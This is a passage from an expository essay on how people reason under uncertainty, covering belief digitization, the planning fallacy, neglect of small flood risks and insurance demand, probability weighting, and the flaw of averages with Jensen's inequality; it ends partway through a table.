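When people were given all four numbers, the less likely snail raised their predictions by about 14 points. It should have raised them by 21, which is 35% of the gap between 20% and 80%. People can evidently take account of most of the effect of a less likely possibility, so digitization is a habit rather than an inability. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a full set of numbers makes people treat the question as a maths problem instead of relying on their intuitive beliefs.

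The numbers may also have made the effect easier to see. People who had only the words gave an average of 66% for something that happens "occasionally", so they can't have thought of it as rare. If "occasionally" and "usually" meant nearly the same to them, swapping the words could not have changed their predictions much, however well they reasoned. The contrast between the two versions is therefore less informative than it looks.

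*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports the same pattern across eight studies. The pattern appeared whether one possibility was more plausible because it was simpler, because it fitted the evidence better or because the researchers had stated its probability.

### When two tests disagree

Digitization can also affect what people learn. Dewitt and colleagues asked 225 people about two early tests for cancer, a blood test and a scan. In one version, the blood test had reported cancer in seven patients and was right about six. The scan had given seven patients the all-clear and was right about four. A new patient had an even chance of developing cancer, and the blood test reported cancer while the scan reported none. Nobody would know for years which was right. Participants said whether they now thought each test was more accurate, less accurate or as accurate as before.

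The estimated accuracy of both tests should fall slightly. Dewitt and colleagues calculate that the patient now has about a 61% chance of developing cancer. We can therefore credit the blood test with roughly 0.61 of a correct report and the scan with 0.39. The blood test's record goes from 6 out of 7 (86%) to 6.61 out of 8 (83%), and the scan's goes from 4 out of 7 (57%) to 4.39 out of 8 (55%).

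Only six people lowered both estimates. A third of the participants raised their estimate for the test with the better record and lowered the other, as if they knew that the better test was right this time, though on average they were only 76% sure. Someone who keeps reasoning this way will trust her favourite test more after every disagreement, when she should trust it a little less.

Another third changed neither estimate, and most of them said it would be wrong to change either before the truth was known. Dewitt and colleagues see this as the other half of an all-or-nothing choice, in which people act as if they had learned either everything or nothing. Changing neither is a much less serious mistake, though, because the correct changes are only two or three percentage points.

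### Forecasts of the stock market

In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) tested whether people are more careful when money is involved. They gave participants imaginary news about a foreign government that would probably increase public spending but might cut it, and told them how each policy would affect American share prices. In one experiment, they also told participants that analysts gave the increase a 70% chance and the cut a 30% chance.

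When neither policy was likely to raise share prices, people forecast a rise of 0.33% over three months. They forecast 3.57% when the likelier policy was good for shares. When only the less likely policy was good for shares, they forecast 0.37%, almost the same as when neither was. Johnson and Hill calculated that this last forecast should have been about 1.75%. People who said they had more investing experience did no better.

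But people asked to forecast a share price may have given the most likely price instead of the average, which would be a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. The most likely price depends mainly on the most likely policy. Johnson and Hill reply that everyone would have had to read the question this way to produce their result, since anyone estimating an average should have taken the 30% chance into account. This reply is only partly convincing, because individual forecasts varied so much that the experiment could have missed a small rise caused by a minority who did estimate an average.

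Their other experiments provide a better reply because they asked for the probability that prices would rise. The correct answer depends on both policies, so giving the most likely value would not justify ignoring the less likely policy. People thought that policy had a chance of about 17%, yet it barely affected their answers. For the market as a whole, they gave a 28.8% chance of a rise when neither policy was good for shares and 30.3% when only the less likely one was, although their own estimates implied 37.6% in the second case.

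If investors digitize, they will overreact to news. Suppose shares will be worth 120 if the government increases spending and 80 if it cuts spending. When the chance of an increase falls from 70% to 30%, the shares' average value falls from 108 to 92. An investor who treats the likelier policy as certain will lower her valuation from 120 to 80, a change two and a half times as large. Johnson and Hill suggest this might help explain why share prices vary so much. They acknowledge that other investors could profit by trading against the mistake, which would tend to correct prices. Experiments on individuals therefore can't show what happens in a market.

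### Getting people to consider both possibilities

People don't always treat the likeliest possibility as certain. In the experiments with children's drawings, Murphy and colleagues estimate that about 25% of answers truly combine the possibilities. More answers than that look correct, but some are lucky mistakes. In one experiment, 35% of answers matched the combined prediction. When the researchers changed the drawings so that nobody had a good reason to give that kind of answer, 12% of answers were still of that kind, presumably because people had miscounted or weren't paying attention.

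Normally people named the child who had most likely made the new drawing and gave the probability that they were right. When they instead wrote down a probability for every child, the share of combined answers rose from 34% to 69%. Telling people the probabilities did not help. Among those who read that one child was 67% likely to have made the drawing and another 33%, only 32% of answers combined the two. This fits the market experiment, where people ignored a 30% chance they had just read about.

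Murphy and colleagues think that a possibility stays in mind if people have worked out its probability themselves. To test whether drawing attention to the less likely child was enough to make people consider both children, they asked only for the probability that this child had made the drawing. Most people then based their predictions on this child alone and ignored the more likely one. Half of the participants even based their predictions on children they had just said almost certainly did not make the drawing.

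People also chose one possibility when two were equally likely. In an experiment with 16 participants, two children were equally likely to have made a drawing, and most participants said so, but more than half of the predictions used only one child's drawings. When one child's drawings were printed above the other's, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the child at the top. Since neither child was more likely, the participants can't have been treating the likeliest possibility as certain. People seem to find it easier to reason from a single possibility, and usually choose the likeliest unless they have a reason to think of another.

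Many people see nothing wrong with this even when they are shown the alternative. In the last experiment, 20 people chose between written explanations of how to make the prediction. They preferred the explanation based on a single child in 45% of cases and the one that combined both children in 35%. The samples were small, but the results suggest that people need more than a reminder that another possibility exists.

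The stakes may matter too. Johnson and Hill cite a 2013 study in which Zhu and Murphy found that people were more likely to consider several categories when some were dangerous. A dog owner may therefore consider that the animal could be a skunk, even if she would have forgotten that possibility when predicting whether it will hop.

### Why people follow one possibility at a time

The psychologist Jonathan Evans has argued that people generally consider only one possibility at a time when they think hypothetically. Murphy and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from Keith Stanovich. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But if she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is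 unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes either way, and each case is easy to work out once someone thinks of trying it.

Johnson and colleagues propose a similar explanation for digitization. To predict what would follow if an explanation were true, people have to imagine a world in which it is true, and they can imagine only a limited number of worlds at once. Imagining only the most likely one takes less effort.

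This effort grows quickly. If each step in a chain of reasoning has two possible answers, ten steps give 1,024 paths, more than anyone can follow in their head. Johnson and Hill accept that someone who must choose one path will usually do best to take the likeliest answer at each step, so digitization may be a sensible way to manage a long argument. This defence is weaker for the experiments, which involved only two possibilities and one further step. It also doesn't justify trusting the final answer as much as people do. The analyst who was 80% sure at each of three stages could have used the same shortcut and still reported that she was much less certain of her conclusion than of any single step.

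### Two certain companies or one uncertain one

Considering several possibilities takes more calculation than considering one, but this may not be the only reason people find it hard. In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) separated the effect of uncertainty from that of the extra calculation. Their participants made offers for a company that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its seller. The seller accepted any offer at least as high as that value. The company was worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, who gained that amount minus the price if the offer was accepted.

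| Offer | If the value is 20 | If the value is 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gain of 10 | No sale | Gain of 5 |
| 120 | Loss of 90 | Gain of 60 | Loss of 15 |

The buyer should offer 20 unless she enjoys taking large risks. Another version of the problem had no uncertainty. There were two companies, worth 20 and 120, and the buyer made the same offer to both. An offer of 120 would buy both, losing 90 on the first and gaining 60 on the second. The researchers doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that each offer earned the same amount on average in both versions. The arithmetic was therefore the same, but only one of the two outcomes would happen in the uncertain version.

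People counted as choosing well if they made the best offer consistently over several rounds and switched to the higher offer in later rounds where it was better, such as when the values were 50 and 54. With one company of uncertain value, 19.7% did so, compared with 41.5% with two companies of known value. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues call this difference the Power of Certainty. With a single company of known value, 62.6% consistently made the best offer. Uncertainty therefore accounted for about half of the drop from 62.6% to 19.7%, and having two values to consider accounted for the rest.

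A taste for gambling does not explain the result. The researchers also let people choose directly between the gambles the two offers produce, and about 69% of those who had faced the uncertain company never chose the riskier one. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for these choices.

The advice that participants wrote for others suggests that many did not consider every outcome when the company was uncertain. Only 26.6% mentioned what each of the two sensible offers would do in each case, compared with 52.5% when there were two certain companies. Some of the rest mentioned the possible gain of 60 but not the loss of 90. In both versions, those who mentioned every outcome were far more likely to choose well. This does not prove that considering every outcome caused the better choices, since people who are good at such problems may also write better advice.

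The result supports the idea that people find it harder to keep track of things that might happen than of things that will, though it was not digitization in the strict sense because the two companies were equally likely. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when people guessed the colours of boxes. If six boxes out of ten are green, always guessing green is right 60% of the time, while guessing green 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. The share of people who consistently chose the best strategy was about 10 percentage points higher when their guess applied to all ten boxes than when it applied to one chosen at random.

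Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe a voting problem in which people need to find the one case that matters. A ball is drawn from a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones, and a committee of one person and two computers wins a prize if its majority names the right colour. One computer always votes red, and the other always votes for the correct colour. If the ball is red, both computers vote red and the person's vote changes nothing. If it is blue, the computers disagree and the person decides the result. The person should therefore vote blue, even though the ball is probably red.

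Only about 15% of people voted blue, which was the correct choice. Most voted for the likelier colour. When the instructions pointed out that a person's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% voted blue. Many people could therefore solve the problem once they were told which case to think about, even though the uncertainty had not changed. Almost half still got it wrong, which shows that they had other difficulties too.

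A later experiment with 162 American undergraduates suggested that the number of cases matters more than uncertainty. The students set wages for imaginary workers without knowing who would apply for which job. With one job to fill, 26.5% answered all nine questions correctly, but with two jobs only 3.5% did. Removing the uncertainty made no detectable difference with one job, but it helped with two. The company experiment had different participants and a different task, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that certainty helps most when there are many cases to keep track of.

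### Planning around one scenario

When a plan has many uncertain steps, people often act as if each will go the most likely way. Johnson and Hill connect this habit, called digitization, with the use of stories to predict the future. A story follows a single sequence of events, so someone who relies on one may not consider what would happen if events went differently.

Suppose a student divides her thesis into five stages, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others. As with the longer plans described earlier, something will probably go wrong, since the chance that every stage finishes on time is only 33%. But any other particular outcome is much less likely (the chance that only the third stage is late, for example, is 8%), so if she plans around the likeliest outcome, she will allow for no delay at all. If each late stage costs her ten days, and the stages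 follow one another, the thesis will take ten days longer than planned on average. (Stages that run side by side can cause delays of a different kind.)

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect a project to go to plan even when they know similar projects have usually run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days, but they took 55. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

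The students had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it could. Their average answer was 49 days, almost a week less than they needed. Planning around one scenario therefore can't be the whole explanation, because these students considered a bad scenario and still made it too mild. In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. They talked mostly about how they would do the work and seldom mentioned their past projects, which might have given them a more realistic date.

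## Rounding small risks down to nothing

Ignoring a 30% possibility is usually a mistake. It is harder to say whether people should ignore possibilities of 1% or less, since nobody can prepare for every unlikely misfortune. People ignore many of these risks, including some that could make them lose their homes, but they also pay to avoid others that are just as unlikely, sometimes far more than the protection is worth.

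### The threshold account

Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, describe a version of the threshold account that Howard Kunreuther proposed in 1996. Each person has a threshold, p*, which she does not set consciously. If she thinks the probability of a loss is no higher than p*, she acts as if it could not happen. A homeowner with a threshold of 2% who thinks the chance of a flood is 1% a year will therefore pay nothing for flood insurance.

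Slovic and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, suggested that people ignore risks below some threshold of probability. This would explain why people in their experiments bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Expected utility theory usually implies they should do the reverse. A 10% chance of losing $100 and a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 have the same average loss of $10, but for most people losing $10,000 is more than 100 times as bad as losing $100, so insurance against the larger loss is worth more. Someone with a threshold of 1% would insure only against the smaller loss.

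Slovic and colleagues also considered that people might feel a $10,000 loss as less than 100 times as bad as a $100 loss. Someone who felt this way would pay less than $10 to insure against a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, but she would still pay something. She would pay nothing if she ignored risks below a threshold higher than 0.1%.

### Bids of zero

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with a probability that ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the average loss except when the probability was 1%. At 1%, some people bid zero and others bid much more than the average loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it persisted over 50 rounds.

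Schade and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used large sums of money and also found that many people would pay nothing while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. This suggests that people don't bid zero only because 4 cents, or even 40, is not worth thinking about. Fewer people refused to pay when the probability was vague than when it was exact, perhaps because a vague probability is harder to dismiss as negligible.

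Some people may not think about probability at all. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1997 study by Huber, Wider and Huber in which people considered risky management decisions. Only 22% asked for information about probabilities. The researchers gave another group exact probabilities, but fewer than 20% of that group used the word "probability" when they described their thinking. The 22% figure is better evidence of neglect, because people can use a number without mentioning it.

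The threshold account does not fit everyone. Robinson and Botzen asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine a house that might suffer €60,000 of flood damage, and offered them insurance at nine flood probabilities, starting at 1 in 10,000 a year. The average loss at that lowest probability is €6 a year, but 783 homeowners (75%) would still pay something for insurance, so most had either no threshold or a very low one. Another 131 were first willing to pay at 1 in 1,000, and 59 would not pay even when a flood was 95% likely.

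However, the homeowners' answers were not always consistent. Excluding the 59 who never paid, 46% offered more at least once for insurance against a less likely flood than against a more likely one. The survey also drew their attention to the risk, whereas in everyday life a homeowner may never think about floods.

### Who buys flood insurance

Real purchases suggest much more neglect. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk American flood zones bought flood insurance, although it cost only about two thirds of their expected payout. A 2021 draft of the paper estimated that only about half would pay as much as their expected payout. Anyone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay more than that.

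Wagner considered other explanations, including a lack of cash and the hope of government help after a disaster, and concluded that they seemed to matter less than mistakes such as underestimating the risk. But underestimating a risk is different from rounding it to zero. Wagner also found that a 10% increase in price reduced purchases by about 2.5%, so some homeowners must have been weighing the cost against a risk they thought was real.

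The right policy depends on why demand is low. If homeowners' choices reflect what insurance is worth to them, Wagner's model implies that raising premiums to match expected payouts would make people better off overall. If they buy too little because they misjudge the risk, higher premiums would do harm, and making insurance compulsory would help. Many homeowners with mortgages in high-risk zones are already required to buy it, but the authorities do not enforce the rule.

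In *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA*, Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025) identified about 2.2 million American homes whose owners should have full flood cover because it costs no more than their average yearly flood damage. They estimated that 88% had too little. Across all 2.2 million households, expected uninsured damage averaged $7,208 a year, with a median of $1,661.

Not all of these households ignored the risk. Of those with too little cover, 23% had bought the national flood insurance programme's maximum of $250,000. About two thirds had no flood insurance, and some of them may have lacked the money or not known that their home was at risk. In official high-risk zones, 69% of the households that should have had full cover had at least some insurance, compared with 25% elsewhere. Homeowners in high-risk zones are more likely to hear about the risk from official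 maps and lenders.

### Small risks that get too much weight

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It seems to contradict the threshold account, because it holds that people give small stated probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version includes a formula for the weight that people give to a probability p:

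w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A value of γ below 1 produces the distortion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

On these figures, people treat a 1% chance of losing $40 much like a 4% chance. This would help explain why some of McClelland and colleagues' participants bid far more than 40 cents, but not why others bid zero. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, but the formula leaves out the first possibility.

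People can also give too little weight to an unlikely gain. *Opportunity Neglect* (John, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,890 people, who often turned down opportunities that were unlikely to succeed but cost little or nothing. Some rejected gambles such as a 1% chance of $99, even though they could not lose any money.

Strong emotion can make a small risk seem much more important. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid it.

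Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that people who have strong feelings about a possible harm tend to think about how bad it would be and forget how unlikely it is. He called this probability neglect and warned that it can lead the public to demand expensive protection against tiny risks.

### Why people dismiss some risks and dread others

Giving too little attention to a risk's probability can lead people either to dismiss the risk or to dread it. Someone who does not distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 one can ignore both or worry about both, and the choice may depend on how the harm makes them feel. Robinson and Botzen found that homeowners who worried more about floods, or who expected to regret being uninsured if one came, would start paying for insurance at lower probabilities. However, these two feelings explained only about 2% of the variation between people.

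An average can hide such differences between people. Suppose half of a group bids zero for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other half bids $2. The average bid is $1, two and a half times the expected loss of $0.40, so the group seems to overweight the risk even though half of its members ignored it.

How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who read a description of the odds gave more weight to rare outcomes than people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare events. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, a family that has lived there for 25 years has a 78% chance of never having seen it flood. Prospect theory's weights come mostly from experiments in which people read the exact odds, while homeowners often rely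 on what they remember.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earthquake simulation in which participants could pay to strengthen their buildings. When strengthening worked, they saw little damage, concluded earthquakes were not very dangerous and spent too little. When it did not work, they assumed they had not spent enough and spent more. After a real flood, some residents commit the gambler's fallacy, saying they have just had their "100 year flood" and won't have another for a while.

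People may also copy their neighbours. In the 1970s, buyers of flood or earthquake insurance said their most important reason was that someone else had bought it. Many knew little about what it cost or how likely a disaster was, so two similar streets could end up with very different levels of insurance.

### Doubt about one's own answer

People may overweight small probabilities because they are unsure how to answer. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, use that term for a person's doubt about which decision is best for her, given what she wants and knows. They think that people with more of this doubt give answers closer to some middle value:

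answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × middle value

The weight λ is 1 for someone with no such doubt and falls as doubt increases. Suppose a woman values gambles at their average payoff, so a 1% chance of a prize is worth 1% of the prize to her. If λ is 0.9 and her middle value is 40% of the prize, she will say the 1% chance is worth 4.9% of the prize and a 99% chance is worth 93.1%. She therefore seems to give the small probability too much weight and the large one too little.

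To test this, Enke and Graeber asked 500 people to value gambles that paid between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%, and otherwise nothing. For each gamble, participants named the certain payment they considered equally good. They then said how sure they were that the gamble's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. They expressed some doubt about 83% of their valuations.

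Raising the chance of winning a $20 prize by 10 percentage points raises the average payoff by $2. It increased the valuations of people with no doubt by about $1.46 on average, and those of people with 50% doubt by only about 79 cents. People with 50% doubt also valued unlikely prizes about $1.50 higher than people with no doubt did, and likely prizes about $2.60 lower.

Enke and Graeber also made some gambles harder to understand, for example by writing a 10% chance as "(7×6/2 − 11)%". This raised people's stated doubt by 45% and moved their valuations further toward the middle, which suggests that difficulty causes at least some of the effect. Similarly, when another 500 people judged which of two bags some coloured balls had come from, those with more doubt responded less to the base rate. In Enke, Graeber and colleagues' *Behavioral Attenuation* (2025), people with more doubt responded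 less to the facts of the problem in 93% of 30 experiments on various kinds of decision.

This account explains why people overvalue small chances on average, but not why many bid zero for insurance. In an earlier experiment that included losses, Enke and Graeber found that people with more doubt were more cautious about unlikely losses, so they should bid more for insurance. Someone who bids zero may have no doubt, because she has decided that the risk does not matter.

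Researchers also disagree about what it means when people say they are unsure of a choice. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to make choices and later explain why they had not been completely confident. For half of the risky choices they explained, the main reason was that they could not know what the gamble would pay. For only 22%, the main reason suggested that they might have chosen badly. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that low confidence is a poor sign that people think they could have chosen better.

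Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, replied that an unpredictable payoff can itself make it hard to know which choice is best. They repeated the exercise with 206 people and also asked them which of the two they had meant. Where the unpredictable payoff was the main reason, people said in 74% of answers that it had made them unsure of their decision. Enke and Graeber admitted that their earlier work had sometimes been imprecise about whether doubt indicates a mistake.

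The 74% supports their reading of the question, although people had only two explanations to choose from. Another of Bernheim and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the drift toward a middle value. When making risky choices, less confident people responded more strongly to changes in the figures. This may be partly because participants chose between two options instead of naming a value.

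Researchers also disagree about whether the tendency to overweight small probabilities depends on risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value guaranteed payments, such as 10% of $25, and found much the same distortions as when they valued a 10% chance of $25. This suggests that they struggled with the calculation. But Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the paper, argued that the result came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the task. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answered that the other 25% still showed the distortions in their average valuations, though not in their median ones. It is still unclear how much of the distortion comes from confusion and how much from people's attitudes to risk.

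### The same risk over a longer period

Small yearly risks add up over the life of a house or factory, just as small risks of failure add up across the parts of a machine. If the chance of a flood is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An event with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of happening at least once in 25 years, and a 33% chance in 40 years. This assumes that the yearly chance is known. If experts think the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it still averages 1%, but the chance over 25 years is about 20%.

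Several studies found that people take a risk more seriously when its probability is given over a longer period. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers are far more likely to take earthquake risk seriously if they hear that a plant has a 1-in-5 chance of an earthquake in 25 years rather than a 1-in-100 chance each year. Robinson and Botzen describe a 2006 study by Keller and colleagues in which people rated a 33% chance of a flood in 40 years as a greater risk than a 1% chance in one year, although a 1% yearly chance adds up to about 33% over 40 years.

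In a 1978 study by Slovic and colleagues, people were more willing to wear seatbelts when they heard the chance of a serious accident over a lifetime of driving rather than on a single trip. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip becomes about 33% over 40,000 trips. But people in this study only stated their intentions, and Keller's participants only rated the risk, so neither study shows how many people would actually protect themselves.

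On the threshold account, the longer period works because it lifts the probability above p*. Combining several unlikely losses in one insurance policy could do the same. Ten independent risks of 0.5% each give a 4.9% chance that at least one will happen. But Robinson and Botzen note that combining risks increased interest in insurance in a 1977 study and reduced it in a 1979 study.

Stating a risk over a longer period can mislead people if the price of protection is still stated per year. Suppose a flood would cost $40,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the average loss is $400 a year. Insurance at $500 a year costs more than the average loss, whether both are counted over one year or over 25 years ($12,500 against $10,000). A seller who quotes the 22% risk of at least one flood in 25 years next to the $500 annual premium makes the insurance look like much better value than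 it is.

When people pay for protection only once, it makes sense to count its benefits over a longer period. Suppose storm shutters cost $10,000 and would prevent $60,000 of damage in a storm that has a 1% chance of occurring each year. They save an average of $600 a year, so someone who thinks only about the coming year will not buy them. Over 25 years, they save an average of $15,000, ignoring interest. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest combining a loan that spreads the cost over many years with a lower insurance premium, so that the owner sees some of the benefit immediately.

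### When it makes sense to ignore a small risk

People have to ignore most small risks because they do not have time to investigate them all. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that this can explain why even people who maximize expected utility fail to buy insurance on good terms. Finding out how likely a rare disaster is takes effort, which may seem greater than the likely benefit. For example, a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of only 50 cents, so spending an hour investigating it would be a waste.

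But a person must already have a rough idea of a risk's probability to know that it is not worth investigating. Suppose a homeowner thinks her yearly chance of a $100,000 flood is probably 1 in 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that it is really 1 in 50. Insurance costs $500. If she does not investigate, she should go without insurance, because her average loss is $290. If she finds out the true figure, she will buy insurance only when it is 1 in 50, which saves her an average of $1,500. Finding out is therefore worth $150 to her, even though she will probably learn that she was right to go without insurance.

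A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on what protection costs or how much it would save. As in the umbrella example, if the average loss is a fair measure of the harm, protection is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

| | Chance in a year | Loss | Average loss | Cost of protection | Worth protecting if the chance is above |
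|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken phone | 5% | $400 | $20 | $80 | 20% |
| Flooded house | 1% | $60,000 | $600 | $450 | 0.75% |

Someone who ignores every risk below 2% will consider insuring her phone against breaking but not her house against flooding. She should insure the house and not the phone, even though a break is five times as likely as a flood.

When a loss would ruin someone, protection against it is worth more than the average loss. Suppose a family has $250,000 and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $200,000. The average loss is $200, but if losing half of what they own is equally bad for them however much they have, insurance is worth about $400 to them. Someone who could easily afford a loss should not pay much more than the average loss to insure against it, which is a reason to refuse many extended warranties.

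Kunreuther and colleagues point out that shortcuts do little harm in everyday decisions where they are usually right and mistakes have minor consequences, such as getting caught without an umbrella. But a small risk deserves attention if a person takes it many times. A driver who considers each trip separately may reasonably think that a 1-in-100,000 chance of a serious accident is negligible. If she therefore never wears a seatbelt, she is unprotected against a lifetime risk of about one in three, even though fastening it takes only a few seconds.

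## Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average

People who work out the average of an uncertain quantity often go on to plan as if that average were certain to happen. The average takes every possibility into account, unlike a decision that ignores small risks. Planning around it does no harm in some cases, but in others it gives the wrong forecast of costs, sales or finishing dates, even when the average is exactly right.

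### The statistician in the river

Sam Savage of Stanford University named this error the flaw of averages. In his newspaper column *The Flaw of Averages* (2000), he illustrated it with a statistician who drowned while fording a river that was three feet deep on average. Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller (2020), in *Variability Matters*, attribute another version of the joke to the Dutch writer Godfried Bomans and object that it is unfair, because any statistician would also have looked up the maximum depth. Richard de Neufville of MIT explains in a lecture that the term is a pun on the "law of averages", the popular belief that pluses and minuses balance, so a project designed for average conditions will turn out all right.

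The book *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2009) distinguishes a weak form of the flaw from a strong form. The weak form is to use a single number and forget the spread around it. Suppose a river is 1 foot deep for two thirds of the way across and 7 feet deep for the rest. The average depth of 3 feet is correct, but a wader who knows only the average doesn't know that part of the river is over his head.

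The strong form of this error is to put an average into a calculation and expect the average result. The Objective Standard's review of *The Flaw of Averages* quotes Savage's example of a drunk staggering along a busy highway. He would be alive at his average position, the centre line, but because he staggers to either side of it, on average he is dead.

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *The Flaw of Averages*, Savage (2002) blamed two disasters on the use of averages. In 1994 officials in Orange County, California, expected interest rates to stay low and described the county's investments optimistically. Savage wrote that the known variation in interest rates implied a 5% chance of losing $1 billion or more. The county did lose that much and became insolvent. In 1997 officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned for a forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet. The river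 rose above 50 feet and breached the dikes, and 50,000 people had to leave their homes.

Both cases show what a single number can leave out, but they are weaker evidence that relying on averages caused the losses. Some investors would knowingly accept a 5% risk of a large loss if the returns were good enough, and no town can build dikes for every possible flood. Savage also chose these cases because they ended badly, and officials elsewhere may have relied on averages just as heavily and been lucky.

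### Jensen's inequality

The strong form follows from Jensen's inequality, a theorem that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. The biologist Mark Denny explains it in *The fallacy of the average* (2017) with examples from nature, starting with one in which using the average gives the right answer. Some single-celled ocean organisms absorb carbon dioxide in proportion to their diameter. A cell 10 micrometres across absorbs 400 units a second, and a cell 20 micrometres across absorbs 800. If half the cells are small and half are large, they absorb 600 on average, the same as a cell of the average diameter, 15 micrometres. The two match because a graph of absorption against diameter is a straight line, so the large cells absorb 200 units more than the 15-micrometre cell and the small cells absorb 200 less.

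In another of Denny's examples, the graph is a curve. An animal's metabolic rate triples whenever its body temperature rises by 10°C, and the animal spends 12 hours a day at 10°C and 12 hours at 20°C. If its rate is 1 at 10°C, its rate is 3 at 20°C and its average rate is 2. At the average temperature of 15°C, the rate would be the square root of 3, or about 1.73. A biologist who used the average temperature would underestimate the energy the animal needs by about 13%.

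A graph of metabolic rate against temperature shows why. A straight line, or chord, between the points at 10°C and 20°C has a height of 2 at 15°C, its midpoint, which is the average of the two rates. The curve bends upward, so it passes below the chord and has a height of only 1.73 at 15°C. If the animal spent three quarters of its time at 20°C, its average rate would be the chord's height three quarters of the way from 10°C to 20°C, which is also above the curve.

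A curve is convex if every chord lies above it, and concave if every chord lies below it. *Jensen's inequality for convex functions* (2003), from David MacKay's textbook, gives the mnemonics "convex-smile" and "concave-frown". Denny's concave example is a leaf that loses heat roughly in proportion to the square root of the wind speed. If the wind spends half its time at 0 and half at 10 metres a second, the average heat loss is proportional to half the square root of 10, or 1.58. In a steady wind of 5 metres a second, it is proportional to the square root of 5, or 2.24, so a leaf may overheat in gusts but survive in a steady wind of the same average speed.

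If X is the uncertain quantity and f is the calculation that turns it into a result, Jensen's inequality is:

if f is convex: average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

if f is concave: average of f(X) ≤ f(average of X)

This holds for any number of possible values. For any convex curve, there is a straight line that touches the curve at the average input and never rises above it. The average result therefore can't be below the line's average height. Because the line is straight, its average height is its height at the average input, where it meets the curve, so the average result is at least the result at the average input. For a concave curve, the line never falls below the curve, so the average result is at most the result at the average input.

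A planner who uses the average input will therefore predict too low a result if the curve is convex and too high a result if it is concave. How far out she will be depends on how sharply the curve bends and how widely the input varies:

average result ≈ result at the average input + ½ × curvature × variance

The curvature here is the second derivative of f, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a gardener doesn't know whether a square lawn will be 8 or 12 metres wide. At the average width of 10 metres, it would need 100 square metres of turf, but the two possible areas are 64 and 144, which average 104. If the width might be 6 or 14 metres, the average area is 116, so doubling the spread raises the error fourfold, from 4 square metres to 16. The formula is exact for squares, where the curvature is 2, but only approximate for most other curves. It doesn't work where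 a graph has a sharp corner, as the graphs of many business costs do, so there we have to calculate the result for each possible value and average the results.

### Leftover stock

The shop owner described earlier thinks demand next month will be 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000 units, each equally likely. Suppose her goods are perishable, so each unit left over costs her $50. Each unit she is short costs her $150 because she needs it delivered urgently. She orders 5,000, the average.

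| Demand | Left over | Short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
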